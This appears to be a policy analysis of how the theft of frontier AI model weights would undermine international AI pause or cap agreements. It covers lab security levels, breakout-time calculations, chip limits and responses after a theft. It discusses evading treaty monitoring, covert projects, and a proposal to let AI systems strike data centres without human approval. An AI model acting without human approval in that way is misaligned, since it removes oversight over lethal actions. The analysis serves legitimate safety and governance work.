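*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a level 5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public. The attacker has years to carry out the operation, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that its state has built up over decades. One billion dollars is about a ninth of what Epoch AI projected OpenAI would spend on research compute in 2025, so stealing a frontier model could be cheap for a government that wanted one.

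The levels describe attackers and defences but don't give the yearly risk of theft. They still show which risk matters for an agreement. A company at level 3 may be well protected against criminals for ten years but have little protection against a party to the agreement that decides to cheat.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

Informal estimates of the laboratories' security have hardly changed in almost three years. In February 2024, the Palisade talk put most of them between levels 2 and 3. In May 2025, *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on data centres and model weights, estimated that most were finishing level 2 and approaching level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*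 (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, as saying they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the assessments and says RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not verify the report.

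Anthropic's own documents still support the main point. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it aimed to protect its stronger models against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. That aim excluded any state programme that specifically targets the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last group covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. One critic thought this could mean hundreds of people, some of them outside the company.

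In April, while assessing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought the errors posed no significant risk for that model but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for stronger ones. In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, according to a blog review titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report lists ten security controls, but the company removed its caveats on six of them from the public version.

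Other developers also have policies on weight security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 11 such policies. However, a written policy is weak evidence of how well a company would resist theft by a state.

These levels are below what Anthropic recommends for the industry. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for security roughly at level 4, though the company doesn't promise to meet that standard unless others do. The recommendation also makes an exception for developers bound by a credible safety regime, who would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This exception makes sense if every party complies, but an agreement that lowered its security standard on that basis would be weakest when a party decided to cheat, which is the situation it was designed to withstand.

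### Known thefts and attempts

No public case is known to have included a frontier model's weights, but several came worryingly close. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported 2023 breach in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Thiergart's talk mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and says nobody obtained the weights.

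States have also stolen secrets that governments tried hard to protect. The Palisade talk describes how China obtained 22 million US government personnel records and many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, a project with more than $50 billion of intellectual property. The fighter plans are the closer parallel to a model under a cap, because many companies held parts of them and the attackers started with the less secure companies.

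Many attempts to copy frontier models don't involve stealing weights. In September, American security agencies warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling US models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). CyberScoop reports Anthropic's claim that seven Chinese laboratories had done so since February. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. These campaigns show how much effort competitors will put into making a weaker copy, but not whether they would or could steal the original.

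### Can a model in daily use stay secret?

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, thinks weights are hardest to secure once a model is deployed. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Nevo as saying there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Cryptographers know from decades of trial and error that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it, but AI developers have no such assurance about the weights of a model that answers questions from the public.

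Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company at level 5 could let customers use a model at all. The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published the following March mostly leaves this question unaddressed, because it is designed mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model for its own research. The weights would sit in isolated enclosures, each within a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and approved software could run near them, and a physical limit on outgoing data would apply even if every other defence failed.

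Under Plan A, the public would have access to the strongest permitted models. That requires some connection to the outside, so the plan doesn't fit the draft standard as written. An agreement could keep its strongest models off public networks, but that would lose much of the benefit of allowing them.

People disagree about whether even models that stay inside the building can be protected for two years. In one online discussion, a participant defined "state-proof" security as an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years, and thought RAND's level 5 roughly matched this. Another participant, who had worked in high-security computing, replied that nobody could expect to protect a file in use that well for that long. They also predicted that companies would refuse the necessary isolation and supply-chain controls, then adopt something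 weaker and call it equivalent.

Even the more optimistic estimate implies a high risk of theft under a long cap. An 80% to 90% chance of keeping the weights secure for two years implies a yearly theft risk of 5% to 11%. At that rate, the chance of theft would be 23% to 43% over five years and 41% to 67% over ten. The 5% used in the earlier calculations is therefore the low end of a range that one proponent estimated for a level of security no laboratory has reached. The totals would be lower if a state did not make the theft a top priority every year, but a cap gives it good reason to do so.

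The Palisade talk is more hopeful, arguing that protecting weights, unlike making advanced AI safe, requires no new fundamental science, and that enough money and government help could solve the problem. It guesses that level 5 could cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and cites RAND's suggestion that the necessary research might take five years. Few companies would accept that cost while their competitors avoided it.

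Private companies may be unable to do much of the remaining work alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that level 5 needs secure government sites and counterintelligence support that only a state can provide. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and the government should require them to.

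### What a cap changes

A cap would remove some of the strongest reasons to delay securing weights. One critic of current plans thought that building servers able to withstand attacks by a state would halt a company's frontier training for months, if not years. A company in a race could lose its lead during that time. Under a cap, everyone has already stopped training stronger models, so the same interruption would set the company back far less.

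The extra years would also help with the level 5 requirements that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and security features inside AI chips. Today's commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be capable of level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. With the frontier frozen, companies could concentrate their strongest models in a few well-guarded places. Their engineers would also change the software around the weights less often, so reviewers would have more time to check each change.

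A cap should also slow the improvement of attackers' tools. Anthropic warned in its August report that AI capabilities are growing faster than defences. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models could take over its hardest simulated company network without human help. If nobody trains stronger models, a company that tests its defences against the best AI can rely on the results for longer, though a covert project might have a model above the cap.

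Other risks grow with time. The August report also warns that companies gain new weak points as they add computing capacity from suppliers with uneven security. Under Plan A, chip stocks keep growing during the slowdown, so the number of sites that hold permitted models could grow too. Operators also have to move the weights to new machines as the old ones wear out, and account for every old copy and backup.

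The number of former employees can only rise. If 200 people have access to a model's weights, and 15% of them leave and are replaced each year, after ten years there will be 300 former staff who know how the company stored and protected the weights. They can't memorize the weights, but they can pass on research methods that would help a thief improve a stolen model. Thiergart and colleagues would restrict what staff with the most sensitive access can do after they leave, but such rules become harder to enforce as more people move to other employers and countries.

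Closing other routes to a model makes stealing its weights more attractive. Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and defences against distillation to have this effect. A cap adds to the incentive because the stolen model keeps its value.

The years before security improves could dominate the total. Suppose the yearly risk is 20% for the first two years of a cap, while companies build stronger defences, and 1% for the next eight. The chance of theft over the whole ten years is

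1 − 0.8² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 41%

The first two years alone account for 36%. If companies finished the same defences before the cap began, the ten-year risk would be about 10%. Early thefts also give a covert project the most time to use the model. Defences completed two years into a five-year pause would therefore come too late for most of the period in which a theft could lead to breakout before the pause ended.

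## Setting the cap, the chip limits and the margin to allow for theft

If nobody can promise that weights will stay secret while the cap lasts, negotiators can write the agreement as though the best permitted model had already leaked. They would estimate breakout time for a covert project that has this model from the first day, and tighten the terms until the estimate is long enough. Any security the companies achieve should then make the actual breakout time longer than the estimate.

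Take three years as the target, the upper end of the range in the September 2026 proposal. The breakout formula allows one year for the final training run, which leaves two years for algorithms to improve. A covert project's yearly output can therefore be at most E ÷ g², where E is the effective compute that the forbidden capability requires and g is the yearly gain from algorithms. With the example's forbidden level of 5 × 10^29 FLOP, the limits are:

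| Yearly gain with the stolen model | Most H100-equivalents a covert project could have |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.4 million |
| 5 | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 400,000 |
| 30 | 44,000 |

The example project, with 100,000 chips, meets the target at a tenfold gain but not at a thirtyfold one. The covert project in Plan A's story, with 500,000 chips, just misses it at a tenfold gain. If the forbidden capability turned out to need only a tenth as much effective compute, every limit in the table would be a tenth as high.

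### Lowering the permitted level

A thief with many chips would lose little stored training under a lower cap. If the parties cut the example's permitted level tenfold, the stolen model would contain 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP less, which the example project could make up in about four months while waiting for better algorithms anyway. The main benefit of a lower cap is that the leaked model would be worse at research. If a model at the original cap would raise the project's yearly gain to 10, and one at the lower cap only to 5, lowering the cap would lengthen breakout time after a theft from 3.6 years to 4.7. A group with 16 chips can do little except run the model as it is, so the cap largely determines how much harm such a group could do.

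Because stronger models already exist, lowering the cap means destroying their weights. The September 2026 proposal would start with GPT-6, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, and its author expects further rounds of destruction. In the proposal's example, an agreement permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and the best public model is Model 5. Someone then leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient, and the authority considers ordering everyone to destroy Model 8. By the breakout formula, such a leak shortens breakout time by only one month if the yearly gain is tenfold, or two months if it is threefold. The effects of several leaks would add up, but the authority could not push anyone's starting point below Model 5, which is already public.

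The larger problem is proving that the weights have been deleted, which Barnett calls an unsolved problem. Developers train a frontier model as many copies on different chips and save snapshots of the weights along the way, so even an honest company would have many copies to find. Tamper-proof logs of the training run wouldn't prove that every copy was gone, because someone could still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. The developer could do this much more easily than an outside spy. Inspectors also can't rule out that someone moved a copy off-site before they arrived.

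An order to delete a model could make matters worse if one government obeys and the other secretly keeps a copy, because only the cheating government would then have the model. Deletion would still leave thieves fewer places to steal from, and it would be most useful for a new model with few copies. Never training a dangerous model, which Barnett prefers, also avoids taking away a model that people and businesses depend on.

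### Trading a stronger model for fewer chips

The September 2026 proposal suggests that a pause with GPT-6 and N chips might have the same breakout time as one with the weaker Claude Fable 5.0 and 2N chips. Under a three-year target, the number of chips a project may have is inversely proportional to the square of the yearly gain. Halving the number of chips therefore offsets a rise in the gain from 10 to about 14. If the stronger model raised the gain from 10 to 30, the parties would have to cut the number of chips to a ninth.

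This calculation counts only the computing done in the final training run, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Larsen gives the Plan A team's best guess that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, halving the chips slows research by a factor of about 1.7, which would offset a stronger model that makes research 1.7 times as fast. A speedup of that size is enough to turn a tenfold yearly gain into a fiftyfold one. Whether two for one is a fair exchange depends on which estimate is closer and on how much better GPT-6 is at research than Fable 5.0, neither of which anyone knows precisely.

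N limits only lawful holdings, so a covert project would ignore it. A lower limit hampers such a project mainly by shrinking the stock from which it can divert chips. If the project can hide 1.5% of the world's chips, it could hide 3 million from a stock of 200 million, but only 300,000 from a stock of 20 million. Lowering the limit would not reduce the number of chips hidden before it took effect.

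Governments would find it much easier to control new chips. The September 2026 proposal points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the densest chips. ASML builds about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, and depends on a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss, for the optics.

Limits on how many chips a country may lawfully hold matter most for an open breakout, where a government uses every chip it has. At a tenfold yearly gain, the three-year target would allow each country only 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the 50 million assumed earlier for an open breakout. Few governments would accept that, because it would end most of their current use of AI.

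For small groups, the parties could limit memory as well as chips. Barnett mentions a memory limit on unmonitored clusters as a defence against training spread across many small sites, and it might also stop a small group from running a leaked model. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, too little for a one-terabyte model unless the thief compresses it. But inspectors would then have to find and watch many more sites.

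Some critics of Plan A would go further and scrap most AI chips and the factories that make them. One of the planners objected in an online discussion that this would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage under Plan A, because lawful companies would have vastly more, but it could be ahead of everyone in a world that had given up its chips. By 2040 the project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient while governments were still arguing about how to restart development. One critic replied that most AI chips probably fail after about five years, and that a country without large data centres and robots would struggle to turn a clever AI into power.

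### The dispute over dry tinder

Plan A would instead let computing capacity grow up to fourfold a year, with an American limit of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032, according to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*. At 40% of top speed, that many chips could complete the example's forbidden run in about three days.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the chips built under the plan to flammable structures that a city puts up to study a fire it has stopped at its gates. In the plan's scenario, the world's computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040. Davidson takes the planners' estimate to be roughly a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in chips. On that estimate, if the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the plan, and a year of progress would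 take two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast, and a year of progress would take less than a day.

Unused algorithms would accumulate too, because under Plan A companies publish their discoveries and regulators ban those they judge too dangerous. A government that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion.

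A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some research takes time no matter how many chips are available, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. To fit a year's progress into a day, researchers would have to find a way around nearly every such delay immediately. This makes the 600-fold figure hard to believe, but even a tenfold speed-up would compress a year's progress into about five weeks.

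The Plan A team replies that algorithms, unlike chips, can leak. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a covert project that copied a tenfold improvement from lawful companies would save 2.1 years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the growth in chips, provided the parties prepare to destroy them, and rates the collapse of the deal as a bigger risk than covert projects.

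Davidson accepts that better algorithms are more likely to leak. He also thinks adding chips is probably the safer way to make AI more capable, because developers can use large models that reason in readable text rather than small ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. He would still start by freezing the number of chips and improving algorithms slowly, because the parties could add chips later if that went badly but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. Larsen grants that a version of Plan A that mainly limits chips might be easier to enforce.

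The planners' reply is weaker if the model's weights are stolen, because the thief benefits from the chips that trained it. The model may be too large to run quickly on a small stock of hidden chips, but a government that stole it and then openly broke the deal would have plenty of chips to run it on.

### Limiting research into better algorithms

Limits on research are meant to hold down the yearly gain, which affects breakout time more than any other number the parties might control. Under the three-year target, cutting the gain from 10 to 5 would let a covert project have four times as many chips without breaking out any sooner.

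Ideas are harder to inspect than data centres. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden advances and about new approaches to AI that might need far less computing power. They admit that their draft would not work if such an approach succeeded. Under the draft, inspectors would check that lawful training runs used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar technique as evidence of banned research. These checks would reveal a new idea only if somebody used it in a declared data centre.

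Regulators would also have to decide which research counts. One critic of Plan A imagines an Indian company that, with its regulator's approval, publishes a paper about a training dataset it used to make its AI smoother to use. Academics then notice that the model also seems smarter, although standard benchmarks don't show it, and complain that the paper is too general for them to fully reconstruct the work. American officials would have to judge the case while dealing with complaints about bias, persuasion and their own companies.

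The planners expect companies to spend less on finding new algorithms if they have to publish them. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, a critic answered that researchers have freely published most of the important advances anyway, including the transformer. The critic proposed restricting advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and having the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

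Limits on human researchers would also do little to slow a project whose stolen model does the research. Davidson suggests that companies could instead protect lawful progress by favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale, and by designing their software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other hardware. The same approach might make stolen weights less useful. If the example project's chips could run the leaked model at only a tenth of normal speed, its 156,000 copies would do the work of about 16,000. However, a skilled thief might be able to adapt the model to other chips. Larsen also lists how to encourage algorithms that work only at scale as an open question.

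### Data centres that a rival can disable

Plan A would make the growth in the stock of chips reversible, to keep the chips from being used in a breakout. The United States would build nearly all its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If either government broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres without attacking its rival's home territory.

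This depends on the victim noticing a breach in time, and Davidson thinks a delay of several days could make it fail. In that time, the cheat might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism or fly in troops to defend the site. If Europe caught up and became a third power, it would have to put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither could stop a European breakout alone.

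Davidson's biggest doubt is whether governments would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own and race. In the plan's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing capacity and China has 20%. Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, in proportions that match the balance before the deal, when the United States had 80% and China had 8%. If the data centres were destroyed, only the stored chips would be left, and China would go from having more than half of America's capacity to having a tenth. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data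 centres without human approval, which would be dangerous if they made a mistake.

Even if the arrangement worked perfectly, it would remove chips but not knowledge. A party that cheated could send out its weights and algorithms just before its data centres were destroyed, and start the next race with a large lead. If the reserves equalled the 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, the American share could complete the example's forbidden run in about three months. At best, reversible placement would return the parties to the balance of chips they had before the deal, but with better models.

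### Halting now or pausing later

The MIRI draft and Plan A combine these measures differently because their supporters disagree about which danger grows faster. Scher and colleagues would halt as soon as possible because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If companies pass that point, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training. Waiting also lets chips spread to more places and gives states time to build large secret data centres, which Scher and colleagues think probably don't exist yet. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. But making superintelligence safe may prove very hard, so they want an agreement that can last for decades, though leaders could always end it early.

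Plan A's supporters worry more about a halt that collapses before it achieves enough. *Introducing Plan A* argues that the parties should finish their work within a decade or two, because preventing dangerous training from ever becoming cheap enough to hide might require authoritarian controls. A long delay would also leave people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. The planners would therefore pause only once models can do much of the safety research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats the amount of useful safety work as more important than the length of the delay.

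The possibility of a leak is a reason to prefer the earlier halt. Under the MIRI draft, a thief would get a model much like those whose weights are already public. This assumes that the halt began before companies had trained models that could do much of AI research, a condition that becomes harder to meet with every new release. Under Plan A, a thief in the mid-2030s would get a model equal to the best human researchers, which is what a covert project with few experts needs most.

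As a safeguard, Plan A makes security a condition of further progress. In its scenario, the parties quickly become confident in their protections and resume building stronger models in January 2030. Larsen says they could stay paused for longer if they were not confident, but that the plan depends on their eventually agreeing on whether weights can be stolen. No leading laboratory can yet protect its weights from a determined state, so if the parties applied this condition strictly, Plan A could begin with a pause much more like MIRI's halt.

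## Raising the permitted level together after a theft

Even if the agreement's terms account for theft, the parties must decide what to do when they learn that someone has copied the best permitted model. They can keep the terms, tighten them, raise the permitted level together so that the stolen model falls behind, or end the agreement.

Keeping the terms unchanged makes sense if the breakout estimate already assumed a leak. The parties can then concentrate on finding the thief. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty lists sanctions and asset restrictions as ways to stop others from developing superintelligence. If those fail, states could carry out "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against the facilities involved. A signatory would have to help with reasonable measures, or at least not obstruct them, but it wouldn't have to enforce the ban against outsiders itself.

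*AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal, would reduce the number of chips anyone may hold if someone published the weights of a model above the permitted level, because the level would in effect have risen already. Its examples are public leaks, where everyone can see what got out. After a secret theft, the parties may not know how large the reduction should be. In the running example, if a stolen model raises a covert project's yearly algorithmic gain from 3 to 10, the project can have only about an eleventh as many chips if its breakout time is to stay at three years. Law-abiding companies would bear most of a cut that large.

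Ending the agreement frees the other parties to race but doesn't recover the weights. If chip stocks have kept growing, as Plan A would allow, the race would also be faster than it would have been before the agreement. Ending the agreement is easiest to justify when the thief is a party to it, is close to succeeding and can't be stopped any other way.

Raising the permitted level together is mostly an extrapolation from Plan A, which proposes raising a capability ceiling anyway, but not in response to a theft.

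### What a higher level can and can't do

A higher permitted level does not lengthen the thief's breakout time, because the thief still has the same model and chips and is just as far from the forbidden capability. It only changes how the thief's model compares with lawful ones.

That comparison matters for some dangers. Criminals with a stolen model will find fewer flaws in software that defenders have already checked with a better one. A government that hoped to benefit from a temporary lead will no longer have one. But a covert project trying to build an AI that can improve itself only needs a model good enough to help with the research, and a stolen model remains just as good at that after everyone else has moved ahead.

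### How joint advancement would work

The parties would first confirm the theft. The victim would have to show its access logs and network records to inspectors from a rival government, and companies share such information slowly even with friendly outsiders. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR researcher, describes how AI companies gave METR information for a report on the risks of their models. Only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all of it for months, until the companies finished redacting it. An investigation under similar restrictions could take up much of the time available for a response.

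Next, the parties would agree on how much to raise the permitted level. Under Plan A, the two governments negotiate a schedule of acceptable capabilities, but a critic of the AI Futures Project points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the plan's scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. A planner replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the status quo. The parties would have less time to argue after a theft, so it would help to set the possible increases in the original agreement.

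Companies would then train the new model under shared inspection. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, would confine training to special research data centres, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would log each company's work. The public could see nearly everything except the weights, some of the data and a few other secrets. The METR researcher writes that this much openness would make it almost trivial to check whether companies follow a rule.

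Testing comes next, and private testing can miss a lot. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, but none found a way to get harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

The parties also have to protect the new weights better than the old ones, and prepare to do so before training starts. Under the supplement, customers could send any request into the data centres that run finished models, but only verified model outputs could leave. The research data centres could send out about one megabyte a second, which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than 12 days. *Introducing Plan A* says that sending out the weights would take decades, but at this rate that would be true only of a model of several hundred terabytes. The parties would therefore need a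 much lower limit for models of today's size. IFP recommends that American defence, intelligence and AI-testing bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility.

Finally, the parties would release the model to everyone in the agreement. Plan A would do this by letting people worldwide use the models while the weights stay in the data centres. Giving each government its own copy would create more places to steal the weights from.

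Plan A thus contains some form of every step after the first. But the plan makes security a condition of further progress, so under its rules a theft would be a reason to wait.

### What each step costs

Every step uses up some of the margin between the permitted level and the forbidden capability. The example's thousandfold margin is three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Suppose the parties decide that the margin must never fall below 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32 times, and that each step raises the permitted level by half an order, or about 3.2 times. The number of steps available is then

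(3 − 1.5) ÷ 0.5 = 3

A second theft would give the thief a stronger model. The table assumes, as before, that a stolen model at the original level raises the example project's yearly gain to 10, and that the gain doubles for each order of magnitude added to the model.

| Steps taken | Margin left (orders of magnitude) | Permitted level (FLOP) | Yearly gain with the newest model | Breakout time if it is stolen |
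|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5 × 10^26 | 10 | 3.6 years |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 14 | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5 × 10^27 | 20 | 3.0 years |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 28 | 2.8 years |

With a target of three years, the parties could take only two of the three steps. Each theft would also reduce the margin left for the lawful progress that a plan with a rising ceiling is designed to allow.

How soon the three steps would run out depends on security. If the yearly risk of theft is 5%, the chance of at least two thefts in ten years is about 9%. If the yearly risk is 20%, that chance is 62%, and the chance of at least four thefts, more than the three steps could cover, is 12%. These figures assume at most one theft a year and that thefts in different years are independent.

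### When the thief can follow

Advancing together leaves the stolen model behind only if the thief can't improve it as quickly. The first step adds about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. A company with a million H100-equivalents could train the whole new model in about six weeks, but confirming the theft, negotiating and testing would take longer. Suppose the new model is ready six months after the theft, and the thief starts training the stolen model further on the first day, using the algorithms it already has.

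| Thief's chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to match the first step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | over 5,000 years | The stolen model falls behind |
| 100,000 | 10 months | The parties lead for about four months |
| 500,000 | 2 months | The thief is ahead for about four months |

The group with 16 chips could wait for better algorithms instead, but that would still take it many years. A single step would be useless against a covert project the size of the one in Plan A's story. Two steps at once would keep that project busy for almost nine months, but would use up everything the three-year target allows. If the parties took five months to notice the theft, even the project with 100,000 chips would be about a month ahead of them when they released the new model.

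The thief could also benefit from the parties' own research. The transparency plan estimates very roughly that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under the openness that Plan A recommends. The estimate falls to 47% if researchers work inside a security boundary and release only redacted reports, and to 14% if the researchers can't leave. Suppose the parties achieved a half-order step entirely through better algorithms. At a tenfold yearly gain, a 67% leak would save the covert project about four months and a 14% leak less than one month, so the response to the theft would shorten the thief's breakout time. The parties could avoid most of this by using a larger training run to make the step and leaving the algorithms unchanged.

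### Rewarding a theft or inventing one

If the thief is a party to the agreement, it first gets the stolen model and then lawful access to a better one. The other parties could deny it access only if they knew who it was, and a government can use a model through front companies. The AI Futures Project thinks cheating wouldn't be worthwhile because a covert project in its scenario has less than a 10% chance of success. One reader replied that China could benefit from joining the deal (Plan A) and cheating even if its covert project failed, because the deal would still slow America down. China would have even more to gain if every theft also gave it lawful access to a stronger model.

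Companies in the victim's own country might welcome a theft as well. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work hard to meet any condition for raising a limit, whatever the condition was meant to do. If the condition is a theft, the easiest way for them to meet it is to guard the weights badly.

Anyone who wants a higher limit could also report a break-in that never happened. Finke points out the opposite weakness in a rule that would raise the limit if AI caused no serious incidents for some time, which is that anyone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. Inspectors might find an invented break-in by comparing the logs with other records. They would have more trouble with a company that secretly gave its weights away, since the leak would be real.

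The parties could discourage both kinds of fraud by making every step depend on a joint decision, and by letting other companies train the new model while the victim repairs its security. But harsher treatment makes victims more likely to hide real thefts. A fair compromise might be to penalise companies that conceal a theft but not those that report it promptly, without promising a higher permitted level in either case.

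### Sharing technology with a laggard

There is a better argument for giving all parties access to the new model. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a technology race between a leader and a laggard. Both do research over many periods without knowing when the race will end. Each discovery benefits its owner, but some have side effects that harm both sides. The first to build a transformative AI wins a large prize. In each period, either side can share what it has found.

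In this model, the laggard can sometimes agree to give up one dangerous line of research if the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard learns as fast as it would have on its own, at less cost, and avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is moderate. A laggard too far behind can't put enough pressure on the leader to make a deal, while one that is very close presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out.

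Stafford and Trager also explain why sharing can work when payments don't. If the leader pays the laggard year by year, the leader will eventually get so far ahead that the laggard can no longer race, and then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and will refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. The bargain can survive even when neither side can fully observe the other's actions.

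The paper's historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian technology with states that promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and only nine have done so. Alliances also help explain why so few have, as the paper acknowledges, and some critics think civilian assistance has helped weapons technology spread.

The model doesn't include theft, so it supports joint advancement only indirectly. If a laggard can lawfully use every new AI model at the permitted level, it has less reason to steal one, and regular access gives it something to lose by cheating. But a laggard that has already stolen the leader's best AI model may have narrowed the gap so much that the bargain no longer works. The bargain also keeps the dangerous technology out of the exchange, whereas in joint advancement the shared AI model is itself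 a step towards the forbidden capability.

Sharing can also leave less time to respond to cheating. In Gan's model, if a follower six months behind a halted leader had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Plan A's openness would spread both methods and computing power, so the parties would have to detect cheating faster.

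### Matching safety research instead

The parties can strengthen the agreement after a theft without using up any of the margin. Gan considers an agreement in which both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it along with the pause. In the main example, the agreement then holds until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

The extra safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides, though it doesn't slow a cheater down. In Gan's simulation, matched research lowers the risk of a catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the agreement game, lowering its assumed risk from 10% to 6.8%. The value of a joint pause to each country then rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring, so they can tolerate a response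 window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9. The benefit remains unless verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

Those figures are for a follower that hasn't stolen anything. If a well-equipped follower has caught up by stealing the leader's weights, Gan's equations give less time. If cheating is worthwhile only with a 12-month lead, matched safety research extends the agreement from month 12.4 to about month 17. If a six-month lead is enough, the research lets an agreement that could not otherwise have started last about two months. If catching up is enough, safety research can't make the agreement hold.

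Safety research is also less risky than raising the permitted level if the parties have misjudged the situation. If the reported theft never happened, the research will still have made AI somewhat safer, whereas a higher level is hard to reverse once people use the new model. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research, since some of it also makes models more capable.

### Conditions for raising the limit or leaving

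Finke's July 2026 paper on exit from AI agreements offers a way to judge theft as a reason for raising the limit. It assumes that the parties relax a cap on training compute in stages, and it gives four criteria for the conditions that permit each increase. In order of importance, a condition should show whether the risks have fallen, leave governments enough control over their own affairs, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties.

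A theft fails the first criterion because it shows that one of the risks has grown. A theft is also hard to verify. None of the eight treaties or treaty systems that Finke reviews loosens its limits because someone has broken them. Finke instead proposes that a new organisation spend the first five years working out conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties still couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

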